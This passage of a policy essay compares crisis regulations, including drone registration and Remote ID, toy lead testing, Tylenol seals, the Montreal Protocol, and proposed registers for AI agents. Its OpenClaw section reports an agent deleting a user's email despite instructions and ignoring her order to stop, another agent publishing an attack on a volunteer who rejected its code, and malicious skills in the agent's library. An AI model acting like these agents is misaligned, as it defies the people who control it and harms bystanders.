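For a drone of 0.55 pounds (250 grams) over a crowded city, the estimated risk was roughly 0.01 × 0.0039 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.3, or one death in about 21 million flight hours. This capability-based threshold was more careful than those in most emergency rules. But it was based on the danger to people on the ground, while the sightings that prompted the rule raised fears of collisions in the air. The registration number did not help much with collisions either, because nobody can read it on a drone in flight, and until 2019 owners could put it inside the battery compartment.

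John Taylor, a hobbyist near Washington, challenged the registration rule because a 2012 law had barred the FAA from making "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft." The FAA replied that it was only starting to enforce an old requirement that all aircraft be registered. Writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, Kavanaugh (2017), in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta*, rejected that argument because the FAA had never applied the requirement to model aircraft. He accepted that registration might improve safety somewhat, but wrote that only Congress could lift the ban. About 760,000 hobbyists had registered by then, according to Kelley Drye's *That Won't Fly*.

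Congress restored the rule in a defense bill that December (Rupprecht Law quotes the clause), and in 2018 it repealed the ban on regulating model aircraft. So the FAA, in its haste, had issued an unlawful rule that Congress later supported.

In September 2017, while hobbyists were exempt from federal registration, a drone hit an Army helicopter near Staten Island. Investigators found the pilot without a federal registry by tracing a serial number on a broken-off motor through the manufacturer's sales records.

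### A license plate that police could not look up

The FAA issued a more ambitious rule, known as Remote ID, in January 2021. It requires most drones to broadcast an identifying number, their position, altitude and speed, and the location of the pilot or the takeoff point. The drones broadcast over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so anyone nearby with a suitable phone or receiver can pick up the signal. Owners of older drones can attach a broadcasting module or fly at approved sites without one. The rule applied to manufacturers from September 2022 and to pilots a year later, but the FAA did not enforce it against pilots until March 2024 because many could not comply in time.

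The signal does not include the owner's name. GAO's *Drones* (2024) found that police had to ask one of 25 FAA agents for it. Those agents covered the whole country between them and also worked on drug smuggling. They typically answered within 48 hours, but most hobby drones land within about half an hour. All seven police agencies that discussed this with GAO said that going through an agent would significantly delay their response. The FAA and the Department of Homeland Security were building a faster system, but neither had a timetable.

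An officer who picks up a drone's Remote ID signal can often see where the pilot is standing and go there without knowing the pilot's name. But the local forces GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID and had received no guidance from the FAA on using it, so the shortage of training was at least as serious as the slow register. The FAA has penalized few pilots. In August 2024 it announced proposed fines against 27 people for violations over 21 months, at a time when it was receiving more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports.

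No reliable national figure exists for compliance. SkySafe, which sells drone-detection services, tested products from seven manufacturers, and ASDNews (2024) published some of its grades. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market, had only minor issues, but Autel had major flaws and several smaller brands showed no evidence of broadcasting. Studies of related rules also found many apparent violations. In 2019, researchers detected 271 flights in controlled airspace and could match only 19 (7%) to an authorization, according to Embry-Riddle's *Most Drones in Controlled Airspace Lack FAA Approval*. A later study used Remote ID signals to count 573 flights between 400 and 500 feet and 781 above 500 feet. The general limit is 400 feet, though DroneXL (2025) noted that some of those pilots may have had permission to fly higher.

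That later study shows that researchers can use Remote ID to measure where drones fly, so they no longer have to rely on pilots' reports. This may be the rule's clearest benefit. The study also shows that some people who obey the identification rule break other rules.

Compliance also matters for security. Justice Department officials told GAO that Remote ID might help them tell registered drones from ones flown for crime. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 drones near stadiums are there to do harm, and none of those 10 broadcasts an ID. If 90% of the other pilots comply, 109 drones don't broadcast, and about one in 11 of those is dangerous. If only half comply, 505 don't broadcast, and about one in 50 of those is dangerous, only twice the share among all drones.

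### The regulators' case

The FAA's best defense of Remote ID is that it made wider permissions possible. The same day, the FAA published a second rule that let small drones fly at night and over people under set conditions, without a separate waiver for each operator. It had said in 2019 that it would settle identification first, because security agencies were wary of more flights by pilots nobody could find. The two rules were therefore linked, though more by politics than by engineering, since a serial number doesn't make a drone safer at night the way a light does. Commercial flights in daylight had been routine since 2016, before Remote ID existed.

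The FAA also expected Remote ID to support traffic management and long-distance deliveries, but its case for this is weaker. Commercial operators told GAO that a short-range broadcast cannot supply the live, networked data those flights need. The FAA had proposed also sending data over the internet, but dropped this from the final rule after technical problems. GAO asked the FAA to find another way to provide networked data, and the agency agreed.

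### Gatwick and New Jersey

On the evening of December 19, 2018, staff reported drones over Gatwick, London's second-busiest airport. The airport closed its runway for most of the next 33 hours, and about 1,000 flights were canceled or diverted, disrupting travel for some 140,000 people. Police arrested a local couple, released them without charge and later paid them £200,000. After nine months, the police closed the case with no suspect. They considered 109 of the sightings credible, but nobody produced a confirmed photograph, and one senior officer said at the time that there might never have been a drone.

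In March 2019 the British government widened the no-drone zone around airports from one kilometer to roughly five. The larger zone may prevent some careless flights, but it would hardly have stopped someone who meant to close an airport, since flying a drone over a runway was already a crime. Registration and an online test for pilots began that November, but ministers had planned both before the Gatwick closure. The detection equipment that Gatwick bought afterwards was a better response, because the airport had stayed closed mainly because nobody could tell whether a drone was there.

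American officials faced the same uncertainty in late 2024, when people in New Jersey and neighboring states began reporting mysterious drones at night. The FBI received more than 5,000 tips and judged that about 100 needed more investigation. Federal agencies concluded that people had seen lawful drones, airplanes, helicopters and stars. The FAA nevertheless banned drones over parts of New Jersey for a month, although the ban could not reduce sightings of airplanes. Fox News' *Mystery drones could be identified faster using new detection tool* reported that local police still had no direct access to the FAA's registration data. Quick access would at least have let them rule out the registered drones.

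### Limits on foreign-made drones

In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones and important components, citing the risks of spying and attack. People may keep flying models that already had approval, and shops may keep selling them. In January 2026 the commission exempted drones cleared by the military and those with mostly American content, until the start of 2027.

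A maker's nationality may matter if the worry is that footage will reach the Chinese government, though the restriction also covers drones from allied countries. Nationality doesn't affect whether a careless pilot flies near an airport. DJI had done more to prevent that than any register. For years its software stopped its drones from taking off in the most sensitive areas unless the pilot had unlocked them. In January 2025 it replaced most of these blocks in the United States with warnings. It could do this because no federal rule required the blocks. The FAA had spent a decade identifying hobbyists but had never required DJI, the dominant manufacturer, to keep them. ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the FAA, says the change raises concerns about drones entering protected airspace.

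### OpenClaw and its mishaps

OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Chinese agencies restricted in March 2026, runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps. It sends each task to a language model, which generates the next step, and OpenClaw then carries out that step on the computer. Users can add "skills," which are packages of instructions and code that other people have written.

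OpenClaw's early mishaps were small but instructive. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that her agent had started deleting her email although she had told it to ask first. It carried on after she messaged it to stop, so she ran to the computer to shut it down. The same month, an agent submitted code to Matplotlib, a popular charting library. When a volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, the agent published an article attacking him. Its operator eventually came forward but stayed anonymous. Security researchers found that 341 of the 2,857 skills in OpenClaw's public library were malicious.

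A register of owners might have helped Shambaugh, but it would have done nothing for Yue, who knew whose agent it was, and little against the malicious skills. Security guidelines from China's national vulnerability database fit these problems better. Tom's Hardware reported that under the guidelines, users should grant the fewest permissions possible, install only the official version, avoid skills that ask for passwords and keep activity logs switched on. The guidelines cover how people set up an agent, whatever its name, but they depend on users following them.

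China's warning to state bodies is compatible with the subsidies that the Shenzhen district proposed, because experimenting is much riskier on an office computer that holds government files than on a start-up's own machine. The subsidies make a national ban on hobbyists look unlikely. Kendra Schaefer, who researches Chinese technology policy, said people were adopting these agents faster than even China's quick regulators could respond.

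### Warner's register of agents

Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act, which would require large platforms to admit agents that their users choose, also includes a registration system. It predates the Hugging Face break-in. Warner released a draft on June 29, 2026, and introduced the bill on July 21.

The June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would require anyone who provides an agent to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before the agent could use a large platform's special interface. The FTC could let providers vouch for themselves at first, and it or an independent certifier would evaluate each registration within 180 days. Registered agents would have to protect users' data, follow users' directions, act with reasonable care and keep records of their actions. The FTC could revoke the registration of a provider whose agents broke these duties,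 and platforms could refuse any agent whose provider had not registered.

This scheme is gentler than the 2015 drone rule. Registration would give access to platforms' interfaces, so a hobbyist whose agent never uses them wouldn't need to register. The FTC would register providers rather than individual agents, so it would not have to count copies of an agent. According to Biometric Update's *US Senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*, the draft is not a general law for AI systems.

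The draft fits hobbyists awkwardly because it counts people who run an agent only for themselves as providers. They would have to register and then owe most of the duties to themselves. Someone who builds an agent to do their own shopping hardly needs a federal agency to protect them from it. Congress could exempt such people from the duties but keep a simple identity check, since a platform may still need to know whom to contact when an agent causes trouble.

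The bill also leaves a large gap. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill does not address agents that control a user's own browser and appear to the platform as the user. OpenClaw can work this way, and Perplexity's Comet does. Hobbyists who find registration a nuisance can keep running their agents through the browser.

### One drone, many agents

Remote ID relies on each drone being a single object with a serial number, and on radio range usually keeping its pilot within a few miles. An AI agent's operator can be anywhere, and the agent's identifying number is only text that someone can delete or copy. Agents can also run in large groups, as in OpenAI's July test, which involved more than 1,200 at once, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

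Cryptography solves part of the problem. A registered provider could give its agent a digital credential that others cannot forge, and a platform could check it at login and reject it once the FTC had revoked the provider's registration. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology find or write standards for this. But a thief could copy the credential from a badly secured computer. The check also works only on platforms that require it, and an agent that breaks in through a software flaw bypasses it.

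Many hobbyist agents are easier to control than most drones because they send every step to a model on a large developer's servers and stop working if the developer closes the account. The developer usually has the customer's payment details too. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw under its ordinary subscriptions, to save computing capacity, and customers had to pay separately to keep using Claude with it. A safety rule could use the same control, for instance by requiring developers to suspend accounts whose agents attack other computers and to keep records that investigators can obtain with a court order. Such a rule would leave most hobbyists alone, but it would also give developers a reason to monitor customers, including those whose agents read private email.

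It would also put the duty on the companies whose tests caused the July break-in. A register of hobbyists could not have prevented that break-in. Sen. Mark Warner's office announced a separate bill to address that risk, the Secure AI Development Act, which would require secure testing of the most advanced models before release.

A developer cannot stop someone who runs an open-weight model at home by closing their account. As these models improve, more hobbyists will be able to use them instead, so developers' controls will probably stay effective longer if they cut off only people whose agents do harm.

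## Who bears the burden of crisis rules, and who gains from them?

Small firms and individuals usually bear the heavier burden, because many compliance costs hardly depend on how much someone sells. Large firms can gain from the same rule if it hurts their rivals more or if they get an exemption. Mattel recalled more than 2 million toys during a wave of toy recalls in 2007. It then got permission to test toys in its own laboratories, while craft toymakers had to pay outside ones. But large firms do not always get their way. Congress later gave the smallest toymakers some relief, and some AI laws now apply only to the largest developers.

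### Why small groups win the details

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that people who share an interest often fail to act on it. Suppose 10,000 toymakers would each save $1,000 if Congress changed a law. Together they would save $10 million, but each would get the saving whether or not it helped campaign for the change, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. A single company that would save $2 million would pay for a $1 million campaign by itself. Olson calls a group "privileged" if one member gains enough to do this, and "latent" if it is so large that no single contribution makes a difference. Latent groups organize only if someone compels them or if joining brings a separate benefit. American farmers, for example, joined the Farm Bureau partly to get technical advice.

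Most industries have few enough firms to organize. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. But business as a whole is a large group and has the same trouble organizing as other large groups. Olson pointed out that it had failed to stop social-welfare laws and progressive taxation. His theory suggests that after a crisis, a broad law can pass despite objections from business, while particular industries or firms win favorable details.

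George Stigler wrote in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation, as a rule, is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." An industry may want subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, or price controls. Limits on new competitors are often worth more than a cash subsidy, which attracts newcomers who then share it. So Stigler would expect an industry to use a crisis to get licenses or standards that newcomers struggle to meet.

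His best evidence came from truck weight limits in the early 1930s. States tended to set lower limits where railroads carried freight over short distances and so faced the most competition from trucks. His test on occupational licensing was much weaker, with over half of the estimates statistically insignificant. He also found that politics often favors the small firms within an industry. Under the 1959 oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest could import only 3.8%.

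An article in ProMarket says that Stigler overclaims, and his phrase "as a rule" does go too far. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes a milder version from his colleague Sam Peltzman, in which a rule can improve safety and still reduce competition. This can happen when only large companies can easily afford the trials that a new drug needs. Peltzman's version suits crisis rules better because such rules usually follow a real injury.

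### Moral allies and unpopular targets

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why some of these rules are so popular. Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers support the same laws because they sell more when the shops are shut. Regulators like them too, because a simple closing rule is easy to enforce. The theory does not imply that the Baptists are wrong about alcohol. Yandle was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission at the time, and he had been surprised to find companies defending costly rules that he was trying to remove. After a crisis, his theory predicts that measures will succeed when both frightened citizens and some profitable interest want them, and that anyone who tries to repeal them will struggle.

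In *Social Construction of Target Populations* (1993), the political scientists Anne Schneider and Helen Ingram focus more on who gets punished. They sort groups by power and public image, and predict how lawmakers will treat each one.

| | Good public image | Bad public image |
|---|---|---|
| **Powerful** | "Advantaged": generous benefits, few burdens | "Contenders": hidden benefits, mostly symbolic burdens |
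| **Weak** | "Dependents": sympathy, but little money | "Deviants": more punishment than the problem requires |

Public attention can make the burdens on contenders real, most likely just after a disaster. Frontier AI companies are probably contenders now. Hobbyists have little political power, so their treatment after a rogue AI outbreak would depend on whether people saw them as tinkerers or hackers.

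This theory's categories are too easy to adjust. Schneider and Ingram admitted that nobody had studied how elected officials place groups in them, and 25 years later Kreitzer and Smith (2018), in *Reproducible and Replicable*, noted that a systematic classification was still missing. A critic can therefore explain almost any law after the fact by moving a group to another category.

### Lead paint and the toymakers

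Mattel and its subsidiary Fisher-Price issued six recalls over lead in 2007, and several dozen other companies recalled products. Lead can cause irreversible brain damage, and lead paint on toys was already illegal. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which set strict limits on lead and on phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic. Robert Adler, a commissioner of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), explained that the act also required makers to have products for children aged 12 and under tested by independent laboratories that the CPSC had accredited.

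Testing addressed a cause of the crisis, since a ban on lead paint does little if nobody checks the paint. But the cost fell much more heavily on makers of small batches. Claims Journal's *Large Toy Maker Mattel Exempt from U.S. Third-Party Safety Test* (2009) put it at several hundred dollars to many thousands, depending on the toy and the test. A $2,000 set of tests would add $10 to the cost of each toy in a batch of 200, but only a fifth of a cent in a run of a million.

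The Act had an exception for "firewalled" laboratories, which a manufacturer may own if it protects the staff from pressure to pass a dangerous product. Mattel had pushed hard for this provision. In 2009 the CPSC voted 3–0 to approve seven of Mattel's laboratories, the first under the new law, and issued no press release. Reason's *Plastic Politics* claims that Mattel spent $1 million lobbying for the provision, but Claims Journal puts all of the company's federal lobbying in 2008 at just over $1 million.

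Mattel's defense was reasonable but incomplete. It owned factories abroad and could test more toys if its experts worked beside the production lines. It still sent some products to outside laboratories, and it had not had a lead recall since 2007. The CPSC required firewalled laboratories to hold international accreditation, and it later approved laboratories belonging to other companies. But a consumer advocate told the San Mateo Daily Journal that the arrangement was "a little bit like the fox guarding the henhouse," and Mattel had just agreed to pay a $2.3 million penalty for breaking the lead paint ban. Small toymakers could not use the exception because they would first have to build a laboratory.

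Small makers eventually got some relief. The CPSC delayed some testing requirements until 2012, and Congress passed Public Law 112-28 in August 2011. The House approved it by 421 votes to 2 and the Senate by unanimous consent, according to ProPublica. Bloomberg Law's *CPSC Moves on Regulations as Businesses Work to Comply With Testing Demands* explains that companies qualified for relief if they had no more than $1 million in revenue and made no more than 7,500 units of the product. Kids In Danger stressed in *President Signs H.R. 2715 to Amend CPSIA* (2011) that these companies still had to meet the safety limits. They also still had to use outside laboratories to test for some hazards, including lead paint, so the relief kept the check most relevant to the 2007 recalls.

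Dan Marshall of the Handmade Toy Alliance, a group of small producers, welcomed the exemption but told Bloomberg Law that other makers had already shut down. The blog Safety and Common Sense (2011) complained that its limits were so low that few businesses would benefit. The CPSC finished its main testing rule that autumn by a 3–2 vote, and GAO's *Testing and Labeling Pertaining to Product Certification* records that the agency expected significant harm to many small businesses and did no cost-benefit analysis. CPSC's *Testing and Labeling Pertaining to Product Certification* (2011) said that testing could reduce the number and scope of recalls and provide an objective check on manufacturers and importers while production or importing continued. The lawyer Sheila Millar reports that a later review again found significant costs for some small firms, but the agency refused to widen the exemption,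 partly because the statute did not allow it.

Olson's theory explains the first half of this story best. One company with a lot at stake won a valuable exception, while most small toymakers, by Reason's account, had no idea the law was coming. It explains less well why a large, scattered group organized in 2011 and won almost unanimously. Perhaps the toymakers joined together because the law threatened to close their businesses, a far bigger loss than the small ones Olson's latent groups usually ignore. Their wholesome image must have helped too, although Schneider and Ingram would have expected it to bring them little more than sympathy. Stigler's strong claim fails here, because frightened parents and the recalls produced the Act, and Mattel acquired only one exception to it.

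### Europe's data law

The toy case shows unequal costs but not the effect on competition. Economists have measured that effect for the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. The GDPR was more a general privacy reform than a response to one crisis, but like the toy rules, it put the same duties on companies of very different sizes.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside companies some 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and traffic measurement. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of each company's squared market share:

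HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large companies extra weight, so the index rises when they gain market share. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these vendors for visitors from the EU, and concentration rose by 17%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and the relative shares of Google and Facebook grew. By the end of 2018 both changes had faded overall, though they persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

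So the large firms gained for a while, at least in relative terms, even though large American technology companies had lobbied to weaken the law before it passed. A firm can benefit from a rule it opposed, so we can't infer who wrote a rule, or why, from who gained by it.

### What AI companies have supported

AI laboratories have backed two California bills that would rely on outside checks. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defense in some lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of conduct. In September 2026 OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules.

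Stigler would look first at the defense in SB 813. Certification has a large fixed cost, so an established laboratory could buy legal protection that a start-up might not be able to afford. AB 1405 is harder to read as a favor to the laboratories, since honest auditors are at least as likely to cause them trouble as to help them. If registration keeps new auditors out, existing auditors may be the clearest winners. National rules could replace stricter state laws, but they would also spare developers of every size from following dozens of different ones.

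At the Senate hearing of September 30, Senator Josh Hawley accused AI companies of supporting measures that would exempt them from antitrust law, let them collaborate and give them a role in writing the rules. "No to them colluding any further," he said, as quoted by MeriTalk. The risk is real, because competitors allowed to agree to slow down their research could also agree to keep prices up or newcomers out. But laboratories that want to slow down together for safety may need some legal protection to do it. Congress could offer a narrow exemption that covers agreements on testing and the pace of training, requires companies to publish those agreements and excludes any on price.

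Other rules are hard to explain as an attempt by large companies to burden small ones. Illinois's SB 315 binds only large developers, with a threshold of $500 million in revenue, whereas a company seeking protection from new competitors would want a rule that burdens small ones. The largest companies still have an advantage under the bill. If compliance costs $5 million, that is 1% of revenue for a company that has just reached the threshold and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger, because a well-funded laboratory could train a very capable model before it sells anything.

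*Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release excludes open-source models (Coleman, 2026). Google, Anthropic and OpenAI reviewed a draft, and their involvement supports Hawley's complaint about influence. The framework still exempts the free models that compete with their paid ones, though. The exclusion helps hobbyists and small developers but leaves a safety gap, since nobody can reliably withdraw an open-weight model after release. The review process is classified, so outsiders cannot check how much the companies changed the draft.

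The framework is voluntary, and so is the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House that September, so Schneider and Ingram might call both symbolic burdens on contenders. That seems to describe federal policy so far better than Stigler's idea of a barrier against new competitors. State laws with binding duties fit neither theory very well.

### Telling capture from agreement

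A company may support a safety rule because its managers think the danger is real. They may also want to stop less careful rivals from gaining by cutting corners, which is a selfish motive for a rule that might be good for everyone. Even a wholly cynical supporter can back a sound rule. Yandle's bootleggers profited from bans on Sunday liquor sales, but the bans would still be sound if Sunday drinking did enough harm.

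Support alone is therefore weak evidence. Bayes' rule shows how weak:

odds of capture after seeing the support = odds before × P(support if capture) ÷ P(support if agreement)

As an invented example, suppose a company that wants to capture a rule has an 80% chance of endorsing it, and a company that sincerely agrees with it has a 60% chance, because some sincere companies stay out of politics. An observer who sees an endorsement should then raise the probability that the company wants capture only from 50% to 57%.

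A company's response to amendments would be better evidence of its motives. If a laboratory still endorsed SB 813 without the legal defense for certified developers, the case for sincerity would be much stronger. If the chance of that endorsement were 10% under capture and 50% under sincere agreement, the same observer would lower the probability of capture from 50% to about 17%. Withdrawing support would be evidence of capture, though a sincere company might also drop a bill that had become unworkable. Drafts and lobbying records can show whether a company asked for a stricter test or for an exception that only it could use, as Mattel did.

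It also matters whether the company follows the proposed rule before it has to, and whether experts with no money at stake support the same wording. After the rule takes effect, researchers can compare the number of new firms, market shares and incidents in places with and without it. If fewer firms entered but incidents did not fall, that would suggest the rule kept competitors out and did little for safety, whatever its supporters had intended. If incidents fell too, Peltzman's milder theory would apply, and legislators could look for a cheaper way for small firms to comply, such as publicly funded testing.

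## When has a crisis response reached the cause?

The toy-testing rules cost small makers a lot, but they did require tests of the paint that had caused the recalls. Two other responses did more to address the cause. After someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules in 1982, American regulators required packaging that shows when it has been opened. After scientists found that industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, governments ended nearly all production of those chemicals. Both responses fell short at first and took years to correct.

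### Tylenol and the sealed bottle

Starting on September 29, 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking cyanide-laced Extra-Strength Tylenol, a nonprescription painkiller. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines, had no rule that would have prevented the poisonings. According to FDA (1994), someone added the cyanide after the capsules reached store shelves. That person could open a capsule, replace the powder and return the bottle, and the next customer had no way to notice.

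Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022) points out that the manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, could have argued that it was not to blame. Instead, it recalled all Tylenol products nationwide by October 5, at a cost of $100 million, according to HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves* (2020). The recall removed any poisoned bottles still on sale, but it could not prevent later tampering.

The FDA published a packaging rule on November 5, 37 days after the first deaths. Most nonprescription drugs now needed a barrier, such as a foil seal or a plastic band, that would be visibly damaged if anyone got past it. The rule applied to painkillers and cough syrups of every brand, and manufacturers could choose the type of seal. The FDA could write it quickly because investigators had worked out the method of tampering within days and suitable seals already existed. Drug companies also wanted a single national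 rule, since cities and states had begun to write their own.

Congress made tampering with consumer products a federal crime in October 1983, punishable by up to life in prison if someone died. The law probably deterred few poisoners, because murder already carried severe penalties in every state, but it gave the FBI clear authority to investigate. Nobody was charged with the Chicago murders, though James Lewis went to prison for demanding $1 million from Johnson & Johnson to stop the killings. To the extent that the packaging rule worked, it did so by removing an opportunity, much as reinforced cockpit doors did, so it did not depend on catching the poisoner.

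The seals did not remove every opportunity for tampering. In February 1986 Diane Elsroth, 23, died near New York after taking a poisoned Tylenol capsule from one of the new sealed packages. Investigators found a second poisoned bottle in a nearby shop. Within ten days Johnson & Johnson said it would stop selling nonprescription capsules and replace them with caplets, which are solid, capsule-shaped tablets. That June, two people in Washington state died after taking Excedrin capsules. One was the husband of Stella Nickell, who had poisoned him for his life insurance and put other poisoned bottles in shops so that his death would look like random tampering. The other was Susan Snow, a stranger who took a capsule from one of those bottles. Nickell's 1988 conviction was the first under the 1983 law for tampering that caused a death.

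A seal on a bottle works only if the customer notices that it is broken, and it leaves the capsule inside as easy to open as before. The FDA tightened its rules for capsules in 1989, but two more people died from poisoned Sudafed capsules in 1991. FDA (1998) required manufacturers to seal the two halves of every nonprescription hard capsule together, 16 years after regulators first required tamper-resistant packaging. It also changed the official term from "tamper-resistant" to "tamper-evident," which is more accurate because no package can keep out a determined person.

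The benefit is hard to measure because tampering deaths were already very rare before 1982. Sneden (1983) also pointed out in *Testing of Tamper-Resistant Packaging* that the original rule relied on a definition of tamper-resistant packaging rather than a test. Poisoners could have switched to food, but capsules had suited them unusually well because people swallow them whole and hardly taste what is inside. The alternatives were probably worse for them, as relying on a timer is for an airline bomber.

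### From spray cans to a treaty

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers used these chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans because they were cheap, nonflammable and very stable. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains that CFCs drift for decades without reacting, until they reach the upper stratosphere and ultraviolet light breaks them apart. This releases chlorine atoms, which attack ozone (O₃) in two steps:

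Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom to start again, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before some other reaction removes it.

The United States first responded by banning CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Spray cans were the most visible product containing CFCs and had accounted for about half of the country's use. Replacing the CFCs was easy, since a pump or another gas could do the same job. But the ban did not cover refrigerators, foam or industrial cleaning, where use kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was back near its 1974 level.

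In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their Antarctic station was falling sharply each spring. NASA's lowest reading of the year fell from 194 Dobson units in 1979 to 124 in 1985, where 100 units of ozone would form a layer one millimeter thick at the Earth's surface. This "ozone hole" was a surprise, because the reactions above need free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the part of the polar atmosphere that lost ozone. Chemists soon proposed that other chlorine reactions, starting on the surfaces of icy clouds, caused the loss.

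Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, before anyone had finished analyzing the aircraft measurements that confirmed CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole. They knew that CFCs could destroy ozone but not exactly why the Antarctic was losing so much of it.

### Why the first target was too weak

The original treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. That would not have been enough, because these gases last so long. If emissions stay constant, the amount in the air eventually settles at:

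final amount = yearly emissions × average lifetime

CFC-12, a common refrigerant, lasts about 100 years in the atmosphere on average. In 1987 the atmosphere held roughly 20 years' worth of CFC-12 emissions at that year's rate. Halving emissions would still have let the amount grow until it levelled off at 0.5 × 100 = 50 years' worth, about two and a half times the 1987 amount.

Countries could correct the Montreal Protocol's schedule because they had made it easy to tighten. Expert panels review the science at least every four years, and a tighter limit on a chemical already in the treaty binds every member without further ratification. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Adding a new chemical is slower because each country must ratify the change before it is bound by it.

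The treaty also addressed displacement by barring members from buying CFCs from non-member countries and, later, from selling to them. A manufacturer that moved to a non-member country to avoid the limits would have lost most of its customers. American law had no comparable power over the foreign websites that took over Backpage's advertising.

Poorer countries had more time to comply, and from the early 1990s a Multilateral Fund paid their extra costs. The fund had a record $965 million for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Its members agreed on only $695 million for 2027–2029, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated that at least $1.23 billion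 was needed.

### DuPont changes sides

The chemical company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In the 1970s it opposed restrictions, but promised in advertisements to stop production if credible evidence showed that CFCs endangered health. It began supporting an international limit in 1986, but in early March 1988 its chairman told senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Later that month an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had also declined over the Northern Hemisphere, and DuPont announced within days that it would stop making CFCs.

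DuPont may have acted for profit. CFCs were a cheap commodity that many companies could make, whereas DuPont was well placed to sell newer and more expensive replacements. A profit motive would make it one of Yandle's bootleggers. But the evidence against CFCs had also become much stronger, and DuPont's timing fits either explanation.

DuPont cut back its research on CFC replacements around 1980 because customers would not pay more for a substitute while CFCs remained legal. So a workable substitute was partly a result of the treaty restricting CFCs. A government that waits until industry has an affordable alternative may wait a long time, since industry has little reason to develop one.

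### Cheating, exemptions and a slow recovery

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced around half of the increase to eastern China, and the Environmental Investigation Agency found Chinese foam factories using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. China closed illegal plants, and emissions had fallen back by 2019. Monitoring succeeded, though slowly, and there were too few stations near other industrial regions to tell where the rest of the increase came from.

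KT Press reports that countries' figures for HFC-23, an industrial greenhouse gas, also do not match estimates based on air samples. Another problem is that the treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces the exemption to an assumption that only 0.5% of these chemicals would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) says emissions from this source, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

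Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the main replacements for CFCs, do not harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, the treaty's members agreed to cut them as well. HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

Even so, the treaty has done most of what it was meant to do. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since peaking around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) compared the pattern of recovery with what natural variation could produce and concluded with high confidence that the fall in these chemicals was the main cause of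 the recovery.

The UN's 2022 assessment, which NOAA summarizes, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 across most of the rest of the world. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). News coverage in November 2026, including The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), put the recovery of the Antarctic hole in the 2070s.

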